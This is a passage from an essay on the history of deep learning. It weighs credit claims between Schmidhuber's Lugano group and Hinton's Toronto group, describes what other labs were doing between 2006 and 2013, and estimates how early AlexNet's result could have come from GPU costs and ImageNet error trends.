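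Dropout differs from Hanson's method, however, in switching off all of a unit's outgoing weights together and in keeping the probability fixed at one half instead of adapting it. Someone who read Hanson's paper in 1990 would have learned that noise can help training, but not that dropout's form of noise would make very large fully connected layers usable on ImageNet. It would have been fair to cite Hanson, but the Toronto group still had to find the version that worked. Hanson is apparently the man Marcus describes as Hinton's defender.

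Priority claims are also provisional, because even a researcher who has spent years on these questions can overlook an earlier paper. In 2015, Schmidhuber named Juyang Weng as the pioneer of max-pooling, for a 1992 paper. By the 2022 version of his DanNet page, he credited Yamaguchi and colleagues, who had used it for speech in 1990, and named Weng only for extending it to images.

### How the press and the prize-givers treated Lugano

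The press did take some notice of the Lugano group in 2012. On 23 November, about two months after AlexNet's victory, *The New York Times* mentioned that a program by Schmidhuber's team had outperformed rival software and a human expert in the traffic-sign final, held more than 15 months earlier. A few days later, the interviewer in The Kurzweil Library's *How bio-inspired deep learning keeps winning competitions* (2012) quoted this and asked Schmidhuber for the secrets of his success.

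Later accounts tend to begin with ImageNet. An article in Communications of the ACM dated the wide acceptance of neural networks to Toronto's 2012 victory and did not mention Lugano. In the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*, Hinton said the victory had shown the computer vision community to be "completely wrong". Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Weiß er etwas, das wir nicht wissen?*, a profile written after the Nobel Prize, introduced him as the man who invented the principle of deep learning, which goes far beyond what he had claimed for himself on Reddit.

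More than one researcher has been called the father of AI. Deutsche Telekom gave Schmidhuber the title in a headline, and Grossberg writes that he is called the father of AI by his colleagues. Hinton is widely known as the godfather of AI.

The ACM honoured "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that had made deep networks an essential part of computing, a description that covers people who made known ideas work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences honoured "foundational discoveries and inventions", and an earlier publication of the same idea is a much more serious objection to a prize for inventing. But the Academy rewarded Hinton for a method that finds structure in data without guidance, while AlexNet and the Lugano network both learned from labelled images. Who won the first vision contest with a CNN therefore has little bearing on the Nobel Prize.

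### Three standards of credit

The same facts about backpropagation can support different answers about who deserves credit for it. According to Schmidhuber's 2015 history, Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson derived a continuous form in 1960 and 1961, and Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation in 1962. Linnainmaa published the efficient version with computer code in 1970, and Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in 1982. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that it could produce useful internal features. Kelley and Bryson deserve the credit if it belongs to whoever had the idea first, Linnainmaa or Werbos if it requires a working method, and the 1986 group if it belongs to the people who persuaded others to use it.

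Crediting whoever had the idea first lets anyone check the claim against publication dates, and it protects researchers who lacked fame or fast computers. Amari and Fukushima could not have trained AlexNet in the 1960s, however good their ideas were. Marcus's essay on the Nobel Prizes includes a comparison with Isaac Newton, whose priority did not diminish when Voltaire spread his discoveries on the Continent. Schmidhuber likewise warned in 2015 that Hinton's job at Google and LeCun's at Facebook gave the two men powerful publicity.

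But the search for a first idea has no natural end. Schmidhuber traces the simplest pattern-recognition methods to Gauss and Legendre in the early 1800s. Early proposals also often leave out the part that later proves difficult.

LeCun told Communications of the ACM that experiments, not theorems, had won people over in the end. He was explaining how neural networks overcame their critics, not answering Schmidhuber, but his remark supports giving more weight to working systems. For years, theorists had expected training to get stuck in poor solutions, and experiments showed that this rarely happened when the networks were large enough. Proposing a network on paper could not have settled that question. On this view, the people who built and tested large networks supplied knowledge that the original inventors did not have.

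Schmidhuber relies on the same standard when he writes about his own group. He calls the Lugano network a "practical breakthrough" and the Highway Network the first *working* feedforward network with hundreds of layers. The case for Lugano is that it combined CNNs, backpropagation and GPU computing and won competitions. Schmidhuber does not claim that his group invented any of the three.

Hinton's Reddit answer rests on Toronto having persuaded other researchers. A method that hardly anyone uses has little effect on a field, so a demonstration that changes what other people work on is an achievement of its own. But success in persuading depends partly on the audience. Toronto convinced computer vision researchers through ImageNet, the contest they cared about. For researchers who map the wiring of brains, the turning point may have been the 2012 workshop where Lugano won, in the view of the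 organisers of that workshop's contest.

Neither Lugano nor Toronto deserves much credit for its work in 2011 and 2012 if priority goes to whoever had the idea first. Among working systems, LeCun's cheque readers of the 1990s came before both groups' networks. Lugano has the stronger claim to winning vision contests with GPU-trained CNNs, and Toronto to success on large photographs. Toronto also has much the stronger claim to having persuaded the field as a whole.

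None of these standards settles whether AlexNet depended on Lugano. Schmidhuber usually calls the two networks "similar", but in one summary of his work he makes the much stronger claim that AlexNet was "building on" the Lugano network. An earlier date makes it possible that the Toronto researchers learned from Lugano, but showing that they did would require evidence of what they knew and when.

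## What other groups were doing between 2006 and 2013

Whether AlexNet relied on the Lugano network depends on what the Toronto researchers knew in 2011 and 2012. The relevant papers and recollections also show how close other laboratories came to a result as large as AlexNet's. By 2012, such a result required a fast GPU program for CNNs, about a million labelled photographs, and someone willing to spend months training a network on the labels alone. ImageNet had supplied the photographs since 2009, and several groups had written such a program, but fewer were willing to do the training.

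### Microsoft and Bonn

Microsoft's document-recognition team started earliest, training a CNN on a graphics card in 2006. The Lugano group later drew on a 2003 paper on elastic warping by Patrice Simard, a member of the Microsoft team who had worked with LeCun at Bell Laboratories. LeCun told Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the field's history, that Simard had the idea of training a network to give the same answer when a character is slightly shifted or rotated.

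Microsoft's 2006 program was written for documents and handled only one network layout. Nothing like ImageNet existed for another three years, so the team could not have trained on a million labelled photographs. According to LeCun, Microsoft's interest in deep networks around 2009 and 2010 was in speech recognition.

Sven Behnke's group in Bonn was working on a problem closer to the one AlexNet later tackled. Its 2009 networks included one that classified cut-outs from photographs and another that took images 512 pixels wide, more than twice the width AlexNet used. Lugano's citation for max-pooling was the group's 2010 comparison of pooling methods. Bonn had GPU programs, natural images and max-pooling before Lugano won its first contest with a CNN.

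The Bonn group lacked training data. Uetz and Behnke trained on 40,000 cut-outs, about a thirtieth as many images as in the ImageNet contest, and their network did far worse on new images than on its training images. ImageNet could have supplied more from 2009 on, but the group doesn't seem to have tried it with a deep network. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, support vector machines won the contest in 2010 and 2011, and Hinton's team was the first to enter a deep neural network.

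### New York University

LeCun had given up neural networks in the late 1990s, when most of the field lost interest in them. He took them up again in 2002, mainly to apply them to computer vision, and moved to New York University the following year.

In 2009 Kevin Jarrett, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and LeCun compared ways of building a network with one or two stages of filters, using Caltech-101, a set of about 9,000 photographs in 101 categories. The two additions that mattered most were rectification, which here meant removing the minus sign from negative responses, and local contrast normalisation, which adjusts each response to the average and spread of the responses around it. With both in place, a network with random, untrained filters classified almost 63% of the photographs correctly, compared with just over 65% for one whose filters were pre-trained and then corrected.

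The study described two ideas close to AlexNet's three years before AlexNet. In its tests on photographs, learning the filters barely helped, probably because 9,000 images are too few to learn good ones from. A reader in 2009 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that learned filters were of little use for photographs.

Sermanet and LeCun used both additions in their 2011 traffic-sign entry. According to their description in the report by Stallkamp and colleagues, they trained the network only on labelled signs, using the group's own open-source library. In 2012 Sermanet, LeCun and a colleague applied CNNs to house numbers from Google's street photographs, a collection with just over 600,000 training images. Their error rate of 4.90% was the lowest until 2013. The New York group had therefore worked with a collection half as large as the ImageNet contest's, but with ten categories instead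 of 1,000 and images 32 pixels wide.

In 2011 the group also submitted a paper to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, on a CNN that labelled every pixel of a photograph with the object it belonged to. LeCun says the network matched the best accuracy of the time and ran 50 times faster than its nearest rival. All three reviewers rejected the paper. He remembers one objection being that there was no reason to learn features that could be built in by hand. He wrote to the programme chair that he would tell his students not to bother submitting there again. A machine-learning conference later accepted the paper.

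CVPR accepted the Lugano group's multi-column paper in 2012, so LeCun was exaggerating when he told Mitchell that nobody could get a neural-network paper into the conference that year. But the rejection still shows that good results with a CNN were not enough to persuade computer vision reviewers, most of whom did not know what a CNN was.

The reason LeCun's New York group did not enter ImageNet in 2012 is not documented. LeCun gives none in the interview, but he describes two things that may have contributed. The group had poor relations with the computer vision community, which ran the contest. He also says that he, Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Ng of Stanford were all "obsessed with" unsupervised learning, and expected very deep networks to need pre-training before backpropagation could train them usefully. He calls it a surprise that pre-training turned out to be unnecessary. His own traffic-sign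 network did not use it in 2011, so the belief can't have been absolute, but it led them to put most of their effort into unsupervised learning.

### Stanford and Google

The group with the most computing power worked from the same belief. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Ng used a graphics card at Stanford to train a deep belief network, which learns its layers from unlabelled data. The network had 100 million weights, more than AlexNet would have, and trained up to 70 times faster than on an ordinary processor. Coates and Ng's CIFAR-10 records of 2010 and 2011 also came from features learned without labels.

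By December 2011, researchers from Google and Stanford had moved on to ImageNet itself. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) describes a very large network that first learned features from unlabelled YouTube and ImageNet pictures. The researchers then added classifiers on top and used the ImageNet labels to adjust both the classifiers and the layers beneath them. As a control, they trained the same network from random weights using only the labels. The table gives the share of images for which the first guess was right.

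| ImageNet version | With pre-training | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| about 10,000 categories | 19.2% | 16.1% |
| about 22,000 categories | 15.8% | 13.6% |

On 10,000 categories, the pre-trained network improved on the best published accuracy by 15% in relative terms, which puts the old record at about 16.7%. The version trained on labels alone fell slightly short of the old record. Anyone at Google who saw these figures in early 2012 had good reason to think pre-training made large networks work on photographs.

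The control experiment was misleading because it tested only one kind of network. Google's network did not share its filters between positions, so it had to learn to detect an edge separately in each part of the image. It also had an enormous number of weights and no dropout to limit overfitting. A year later, on a selection of 10,184 categories, a version of AlexNet trained only on labeled images raised the share of images with the right label among five guesses from 39.1% to 59.1%, a relative gain of about 50%. The two measures differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap between 15% and 50%.

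Google also chose different hardware. In 2012 Jeffrey Dean, Ng and colleagues described a system for spreading the training of one network over many machines. The cluster had over 10,000 processor cores, according to *Fast Image Scanning with Deep Max-Pooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (Giusti, Cireşan and colleagues, 2013). Toronto trained AlexNet on two gaming cards. Google had the data, the money and an interest in ImageNet before Toronto's result, and it could have afforded to train an AlexNet more easily than any of the other groups. But it needed a different design, and it had some evidence of its own against trying one.

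### Did Lugano consider ImageNet?

Schmidhuber's group in Lugano didn't share the belief in pre-training. In March 2012 he emailed a list of his laboratory's contest wins to a computational neuroscience mailing list, followed by the sentence "No unsupervised pre-training is required" (Schmidhuber, 2012). His group was the most publicly committed to the approach that won ImageNet six months later.

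The Lugano group also had the equipment. The computer it used for the traffic signs held four GTX 580 cards, twice as many as AlexNet needed. Its program trained each network on a single card, so it would have needed new code to train a network as large as AlexNet. A smaller network might still have won. In Toronto's tests, a network on one card with half as many filters had a top-5 error only 1.2 points higher, and SuperVision won by far more than that. But that smaller network used Toronto's other techniques, and Lugano's program was slower than Toronto's.

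It is unknown whether the group ever considered entering ImageNet. Schmidhuber's history of the contests gives the exact dates of his team's victories but mentions neither a plan to enter ImageNet nor a decision against it. His other remarks show that the group was focused on medical and industrial uses. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), he named biomedical imaging as one of the most important applications of the group's methods, and the steelmaker ArcelorMittal was using them to find defects. The result of the tumour contest came on 10 September 2012, and SuperVision's ImageNet entry is dated 30 September, so the Lugano group would have had to prepare for both contests over the same summer.

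It was also working on a different technical problem. To outline cells, the program had to run its network once for every pixel of a slice. On a GTX 580 this took 493 seconds for one image of 512 by 512 pixels, or about four hours for the 30 test slices of the brain-tissue contest. The squares around neighbouring pixels overlap almost completely, so nearly all the arithmetic was repeated. Giusti and colleagues rearranged the calculation to do each convolution only once for the whole image, which in theory cut the number of operations by a factor of 780. Even a plain version on an ordinary processor then finished in 15 seconds. This was a considerable advance for medical images, but it didn't help with sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, because that task runs the network only a few times per picture.

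In the same report, from February 2013, the group described AlexNet as "another flavor" of deep network that had greatly improved accuracy on part of ImageNet. It seems to have regarded the result as one more success for a method it had already proved. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, published by the Computer History Museum, argues that the Lugano victories did not change computer vision because the datasets were small. If the Lugano researchers thought they had already proved their method, they had little reason to prove it again on a larger dataset.

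### How Toronto came to ImageNet

Hinton's students began using GPUs for speech and small images. In 2009 the group trained a speech-recognition network with CUDA, and the quality of the results surprised him. He later said that he had told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, and that Nvidia refused when he then asked for a free one.

That year Krizhevsky also published CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs on which Lugano, Stanford and Toronto would compete, and wrote his first GPU program for CNNs. Quartz's *The inside story of how AI got good enough*, based on interviews with him and Sutskever, traces the idea to papers in which researchers had used GPUs for restricted Boltzmann machines, an earlier type of network that learns without labels. Stanford's 2009 network was also built from restricted Boltzmann machines. Krizhevsky thought GPUs might be as useful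 for networks with more layers.

By 2011 Alex Krizhevsky had written cuda-convnet, a program that trained small CNNs on CIFAR-10. The Toronto and Lugano groups were about level on that benchmark. The Toronto group's best network of mid-2012, trained with dropout but without distorted images, misclassified 15.6% of the test images. The Lugano group's colour networks, trained with distorted images but without dropout, averaged 15.9%.

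The accounts agree that Sutskever proposed tackling ImageNet. He believed that networks would keep improving with more data, and when he learned of the dataset in 2011, he realised that Krizhevsky's code "was capable of solving ImageNet". He said this was highly non-obvious at the time. Hsu, whose text Hinton reviewed, reports that Sutskever then persuaded Krizhevsky to take it on. Hinton summarised their roles as "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work".

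Hinton had a separate reason to try ImageNet. In 2011 he was asking colleagues what would convince them that neural networks were the future. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who doubted it, first suggested another contest, PASCAL, then recommended ImageNet when Hinton objected that PASCAL's dataset was too small. Both stories can be true, since Sutskever saw that the problem was solvable and Malik told Hinton that solving it would persuade the sceptics.

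According to Quartz, Hinton, the Toronto group's most senior member, at first resisted the project because the network would be trained on labelled pictures, and he preferred learning without labels. The same preference held back the groups in New York and at Google, but the Toronto group went ahead on a student's judgement.

Krizhevsky took six months to match the existing ImageNet results and another six to reach the result he submitted. Counting back from the end of September 2012, he must have started around the autumn of 2011 and matched hand-designed features in the spring. For the first six months, one of the best GPU programmers in the field had no evidence that his method was better than hand-designed features. A group with a slower program or less conviction might well have given up during that time.

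### What Toronto took from Lugano

Krizhevsky wrote his first GPU program for CNNs in 2009, before Lugano's first paper on GPU-trained networks, and AlexNet's code grew out of his own, so it did not start from Lugano's published work. But Lugano's results could have influenced the decision to try ImageNet, which came after the group's January 2011 report and probably after the traffic-sign final that August. Lugano's work was not hard to find, since the group also spoke that year on fast deep networks for vision at a conference held at Google's headquarters in California.

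Krizhevsky and his Toronto colleagues knew of Lugano's work by the time they wrote their paper, which cites two Lugano reports, from January 2011 and February 2012. They use the committee's MNIST result to show that computers approach human performance on some simple tasks. They list both reports, along with Simard's 2003 paper, as examples of enlarging a training set with altered images. They also compare their two-card layout with Lugano's columns. They do not credit Lugano for the decision to use GPUs, for max-pooling or for leaving out pre-training.

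Writers may not cite everything that influenced them, so asking where each component could have come from is a better check than reading the citation list.

| Component | In Lugano's networks | In AlexNet | Earlier source open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN trained by backpropagation | yes | yes | LeCun's group, 1989 |
| Programming in CUDA | yes | yes | Nvidia |
| Altered training images | yes | yes | Simard and colleagues, 2003 |
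| Max-pooling | yes | yes | Yamaguchi and colleagues, 1990; Bonn, 2010 |
| Rectified units | no | yes | Fukushima, 1969; Toronto, 2010 |
| Normalisation between layers | no | yes | New York, 2009 (a related method) |
| Dropout | no | yes | none in this form |

Everything AlexNet shares with the Lugano group's network was available elsewhere, and the components that set AlexNet apart did not come from Lugano. The Lugano group itself relied on Krizhevsky's work, since it measured its progress on photographs with CIFAR-10, a collection he had published.

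The table does not rule out that Lugano's work encouraged Toronto. Lugano had shown since 2010 that plain supervised training could beat pre-trained networks, and this might have made it easier to set Hinton's objection aside. A later revision of Bengio and colleagues' *Representation Learning* (2012) cites four papers as evidence that very deep networks can learn from labels alone, given enough labels and a suitable starting point. They are Lugano's 2010 paper, two 2011 papers by Glorot and colleagues and by Seide and colleagues, and AlexNet. Lugano's was the first, but by the autumn of 2011 Toronto could also have learned this from other groups.

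Schmidhuber's claims go further than this evidence. In December 2013 he wrote that groups at Toronto, Stanford and Google had "adopted" Lugano's networks. AlexNet shows no sign of Lugano's code or of any technique unique to Lugano. "Adopted" fits Google's 2011 network even less, because that network relied on pre-training and did not share its filters. It would be fair to say that Lugano's work informed Toronto's, since the Toronto researchers had read and discussed the Lugano reports. Sutskever, Krizhevsky and Hinton have attributed the project to their own code and the new dataset, though all three have an interest in that version and were speaking years later.

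### The entrants of 2013

Almost all the leading ImageNet entrants in 2013 had learned from AlexNet, so their success is not good evidence that it was dispensable. Most teams switched to CNNs within a year of Toronto's win, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, reports that by 2014 all the top contestants relied heavily on them. Oxford came third in 2012 with hand-designed features and was among the leaders in 2014 with a very deep CNN.

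Google quickly copied AlexNet after the 2012 contest. It had an intern, Wojciech Zaremba, recreate Krizhevsky's network from the paper, and named the approximation WojNet after him. Within months, Google acquired the original network and hired its inventors. A capable programmer evidently did not need Toronto's code once the paper was out, so a team that wrote its own program in 2013 may still have taken its design from AlexNet.

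Matthew Zeiler's company, Clarifai, won the ImageNet classification task in 2013. Zeiler had been Rob Fergus's doctoral student at New York University, where in 2011 they were working on networks that learned features without labels. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) followed in January 2013, three months after Toronto's ImageNet result. They ran their experiments on Toronto's program, cuda-convnet, and began with the layout of Toronto's dropout network, along with its rectified units, normalisation and overlapping pooling squares. Their contribution was to pick a response from each square at random, with strong responses more likely to be picked, instead of always taking the largest. This lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from Toronto's 15.6% to 15.1%.

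Sermanet and LeCun have a better claim to independence. Their team, OverFeat, won the 2013 task of locating the object in the picture. In 2011 they had already used rectification, normalisation and a CNN trained only on labels, and they had their own software. But the network they entered in 2013 closely resembled AlexNet, so we can't tell from that win what they would have built without it. They lacked dropout until Toronto published it in July 2012, and their software may not have been fast enough. Zeiler and Fergus, at the same university, still chose Krizhevsky's library, which they called "extremely efficient".

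## Estimating how early or late the result could have come

The groups that entered ImageNet in 2013 could copy AlexNet, so their results can't show when the breakthrough would have come without it. Two calculations give rough limits, though neither can show whether anyone else would have tried. The cost of training shows how early a laboratory could have afforded the result. The contest's error rates for 2010 and 2011 show how quickly methods using hand-designed features were improving, and therefore how far ahead of that trend AlexNet was.

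### The cost of the winning run

AlexNet took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 cards. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the computing behind well-known networks, estimates the amount of arithmetic in two ways. One is to count the operations:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.72 billion multiplications × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷.

The factor of 2 is there because every multiplication comes with an addition. The factor of 3 is there because backpropagation takes about twice as much work as computing the network's answer. The other way starts from the training time and the rated speed of the cards:

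2 cards × 1.58 trillion operations per second × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷.

The 0.33 is OpenAI's assumption, based on its own experience, that a program runs at about a third of a card's rated speed. The two methods' results differ by only about 6%, although OpenAI warns that the second method can easily be off by a factor of two.

The reported training time is therefore plausible, and Toronto's program must have run at nearly a third of the cards' rated speed. That was unusual at the time, though ordinary by later standards. Lugano's program did roughly a tenth as much arithmetic per GPU-hour, so the quality of the program could matter more than the age of the card.

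### The same run on the cards of 2009

The GTX 285 went on sale in January 2009. Cireşan and colleagues found it two to three times slower than the GTX 480. If the same ratio held between the GTX 285 and the newer cards used to train AlexNet, training on two GTX 285 cards would have taken 10 to 18 days.

This range is rough. The true time could be longer because AlexNet used the GTX 580, which was somewhat faster than the GTX 480. But the Lugano group had written its program for the newer card, and a program written for the older card would have lost less speed.

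A laboratory could also have stopped training early. Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained AlexNet for *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 78.8% of images after 62 passes through the training data, and for 79.1% after all 90. Stopping at 62 would have cut the training time on the 2009 cards to between 7 and 12 days.

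Training on an ordinary processor was much less practical. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) puts the speed-up from GPUs at 5 to 15 times at first and more than 35 times by 2012. At 35 times, AlexNet's 11 GPU-days of training would have taken about 385 days on one ordinary processor.

Memory was a harder limit than speed. AlexNet needed about 2 GB on each of its two cards, and a standard GTX 285 had 1 GB. The 61 million weights, with a gradient and a momentum value stored for each, took up about 0.73 GB at four bytes per number, or 0.37 GB per card. If the rest of the memory use was proportional to batch size, cutting the batch from 128 images to 32 would have reduced the total to about 0.8 GB per card. That would just have fitted, but training would have been slower. A richer laboratory could have bought Nvidia's Tesla C1060, a 4 GB card for scientific computing released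 in 2008.

More cards could have made up for slow ones. Epoch AI's *introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* estimates how large a network a laboratory could have trained on GTX 580 cards with an unlimited budget. The simulation gives 10²⁶ operations in three months, about 200 million times as many as AlexNet needed. That would have taken 16 million cards costing around $5 billion. Some of the inputs are guesses, and OpenAI notes that even from 2012 to 2014 few groups had the means to train on many GPUs at once. Still, AlexNet was far below the limit of the hardware. At Epoch AI's price of around $300 per card, going from two cards to six would have cost about $1,200 and required dividing the network further.

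### The cards of 2006 to 2008

*Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) dates CUDA's introduction to 2007. A leading card of that period, the 8800 GTX, had 768 MB of memory and a rated speed of about 346 billion operations per second, a little over a fifth of the GTX 580's. If two of these cards had run as efficiently as AlexNet's did, they would have needed 23 to 27 days to train it. They would probably have been less efficient, since they lacked the newer cache and had room only for small batches, so six to eight weeks is a more realistic guess.

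A patient group could have accepted slow training on the 2007 cards, but it would have had no dataset like ImageNet, so the cards' speed doesn't change the earliest date for this particular result.

*The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that unsuitable hardware delayed the recognition of deep networks by decades, because most of the algorithms already existed. This is a good explanation for the 1990s. By these estimates, though, adequate GPUs were on sale three to five years before AlexNet, so hardware can't explain the last few years of the delay.

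### The earliest feasible date

ImageNet's creators first presented it as a conference poster in 2009, and the yearly contest began in 2010, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) by AI Impacts, a project that studies the pace of AI progress. The 2009 collection already had about 3.2 million photographs, more than twice as many as AlexNet's training set, so someone who already knew AlexNet's design could have trained it in the second half of 2009.

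Nobody had that design in 2009, and finding it took many training runs before the final one. Krizhevsky worked on ImageNet for about a year. Suppose another programmer of his ability had started in June 2009. If none of Krizhevsky's year was spent waiting for the cards to finish training runs, the result would have come in the middle of 2010. If all of it was spent waiting, the first ten months on GTX 285 cards would have achieved only as much as three to five months on Toronto's cards. The GTX 480 went on sale in the spring of 2010, and the remaining seven to nine months of work on it would have produced the result around the end of that year.

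The earliest feasible date is therefore late 2009 if the design was already known, and the second half of 2010 for a group working at Toronto's pace. AlexNet won in September 2012, about three years after the first date and two after the second.

These dates assume that the group also found the right techniques. Without rectified linear units, which made training six times faster, each run on 2009 cards might have taken two to three and a half months instead of 10 to 18 days. Dropout could have been invented on the hardware of 2009.

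*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) gives 2010 as its preferred start of the deep learning era, before AlexNet, partly because networks with about as many layers already existed and partly because speech researchers were adopting deep networks. That date fits the cost estimate. But the Lugano group's deep networks of 2010 recognized digits, so they show only that training many layers was possible, not that anyone was close to a result on large photographs. According to OpenAI, using GPUs for machine learning was uncommon before 2012, so only a few groups could have produced the result that early.

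### AlexNet against the contest trend

The second calculation uses the contest's error rates. It comes from *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (AI Impacts, 2020), part of an investigation into sudden jumps in progress. The investigation measured each jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, and looked for jumps of more than ten years. AlexNet was not one by any of three measures of error.

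The contest's best top-5 error fell 2.4 percentage points, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. At that rate, it would have been 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's entry trained only on contest data had an error of 16.4%, which is 7.0 points lower. Falling another 7.0 points at the same rate would have taken 2.9 years, until near the end of 2014. The first contest to reach 16.4% would then have been the one in 2015.

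Errors usually get harder to remove as fewer remain, and a straight-line trend in the error rate would eventually fall below zero. AI Impacts therefore considered it more plausible that the logarithm of the error rate, or its reciprocal (one divided by the error rate), changes by the same amount each year. The table gives the calculation for each assumption.

| What changes steadily | Change from 2010 to 2011 | Expected error in 2012 | AlexNet's lead |
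|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points lower | 23.4% | 2.9 years |
| Logarithm of the error | error 8.5% lower | 23.6% | 4.1 years |
| Reciprocal of the error | 0.0033 higher | 23.8% | 5.7 years |

AI Impacts rounds these leads to three, four and six years. The three assumptions give nearly the same prediction for 2012, but the leads differ because each assumption has to be extrapolated several more years to reach AlexNet's error. AI Impacts' own reasoning supports four to six years better than three.

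### How little two contests can show

A straight line fits any two points exactly, and so do the other two curves. The data therefore don't show which curve is right or how much the results vary from year to year. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous" for this reason.

The lead also depends heavily on the first year's improvement. If that improvement is s points, the straight-line lead in years is

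9.4 / s − 1,

where 9.4 is the difference between 25.8 and 16.4. With s = 2.4 the lead is 2.9 years, and with s = 1.4 it is 5.7 years. If s had been less than about 0.85, AlexNet would have passed the ten-year threshold.

Results are hard to compare from one contest to the next because the categories and the entrants changed. The organisers changed some of the 1,000 categories between 2010 and 2011, and again before 2012. Eleven teams took part in 2010 and only four in 2011, and NEC, which won in 2010, did not return. The 2011 winner, Xerox's research centre in Europe, had lowered its own error from 33.6% to 25.8%, more than three times the improvement from the 2010 winner to the 2011 winner. Chance in choosing the test images matters much less, because the test sets were large. For AlexNet's 16.4%, the organisers give a 99.9% confidence interval of 16.0% to 16.8%.

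The other teams' 2012 results add a third data point. The best of them, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. A straight line fitted to 28.2%, 25.8% and 26.2% falls by only one percentage point a year, which puts AlexNet about nine years ahead. Fitting the line to logarithms instead increases the lead to about twelve years, which exceeds AI Impacts' threshold. AI Impacts had good reason to leave out the 2012 rivals, because it was measuring AlexNet against earlier progress, but they are relevant to how hand-designed features would have fared without AlexNet.

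Tokyo's own error rate, however, fell from 44.6% in 2010 to 36.0% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012. At that pace, the team would have matched AlexNet in about a year. It was unlikely to keep that pace, because it was catching up with methods that other teams already had, but the estimate still depends heavily on which team's results are extrapolated.

The contest data therefore suggest that AlexNet was several years ahead of the trend in hand-designed features. Three years is closer to the low end of the reasonable estimates than to the middle. These figures don't measure how much later the breakthrough would have come without AlexNet, because another group could have trained a deep network long before hand-designed features caught up.

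### How quickly the cost fell afterwards

Later networks needed far less computing to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of published networks and stopped each one when it reached the accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet. They calculated the computing used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and passes. By 2019 the computing needed had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. At the pace of the original Moore's law, hardware would have become only about 11 times more efficient over the same period.

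The last column of the table below divides the estimate of 10 to 18 days on two GTX 285 cards by each network's saving.

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total saving | Time on two 2009 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 11 times | 0.38 times | 4.3 times | 2 to 4 days |
| MobileNet, 2017 | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times | 22 to 39 hours |
| ShuffleNet v2, 2018 | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times | 10 to 17 hours |
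| EfficientNet-b0, 2019 | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times | 5 to 10 hours |

GoogLeNet used more than twice as many operations per pass as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh of the passes. The estimated training times are optimistic, because some newer networks break the work into small, sparse operations that older cards would have handled badly. Even so, a researcher who knew the designs of 2014 could probably have matched AlexNet on 2009 cards within a week or two, so knowledge of what to build was scarcer than computing power.

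The factor of 44 depends on how it is measured. Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate of the newer networks more smoothly than usual, which often increased the measured saving by two to four times. If the Toronto team had stopped training AlexNet after 62 passes, the factor would have been 30.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, object more broadly that the measured savings depend on the accuracy target. An older network can reach an easy target with somewhat more computing, so newer designs seem to save little, but it may never reach a hard one, in which case they seem to save an enormous amount. They calculate that the choice of target could change Hernandez and Brown's rate by about a factor of ten. Hernandez and Brown had checked only one harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, but it reassuringly gave almost the same halving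 time, 17 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to 124 ImageNet networks, with separate terms for computing, data and the year of publication. They estimate that the computing needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They attribute about 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to better algorithms and the rest to more computing.

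Running these rates backwards from 2012 suggests how much longer training would have taken a 2009 group using the designs of its own time. With a halving time of 16 months, three years is a factor of 4.8, which would turn the 10 to 18 days into seven to twelve weeks. With a halving time of nine months, the factor is 16, and a single run would take five to ten months. The ends of Erdil and Besiroglu's interval give factors of 2.7 and 512, so the calculation gives little indication of whether the older designs would have made training inconvenient or impossible.

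The steady rate may not apply before 2012. Hernandez and Brown point out that they could measure savings only after some network had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so their figures leave out the progress that first made this accuracy possible. They suspect that this earlier progress was larger, and suggest that the first system with a new ability might need a hundredth or less of the compute that scaling up earlier systems would have taken. The poor result of Google's labels-only network in 2011 supports their suspicion, since it suggests that a group with the wrong design could not have matched AlexNet's result just by using more machines.

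## What counts of simultaneous discoveries show

Training costs and contest trends can't show whether another group would have produced AlexNet's result. Sociologists have studied this question for discoveries in general by counting multiple discoveries, in which two or more people independently make the same finding. If most findings have several finders, losing one finder should rarely delay a discovery for long.

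### The classic lists

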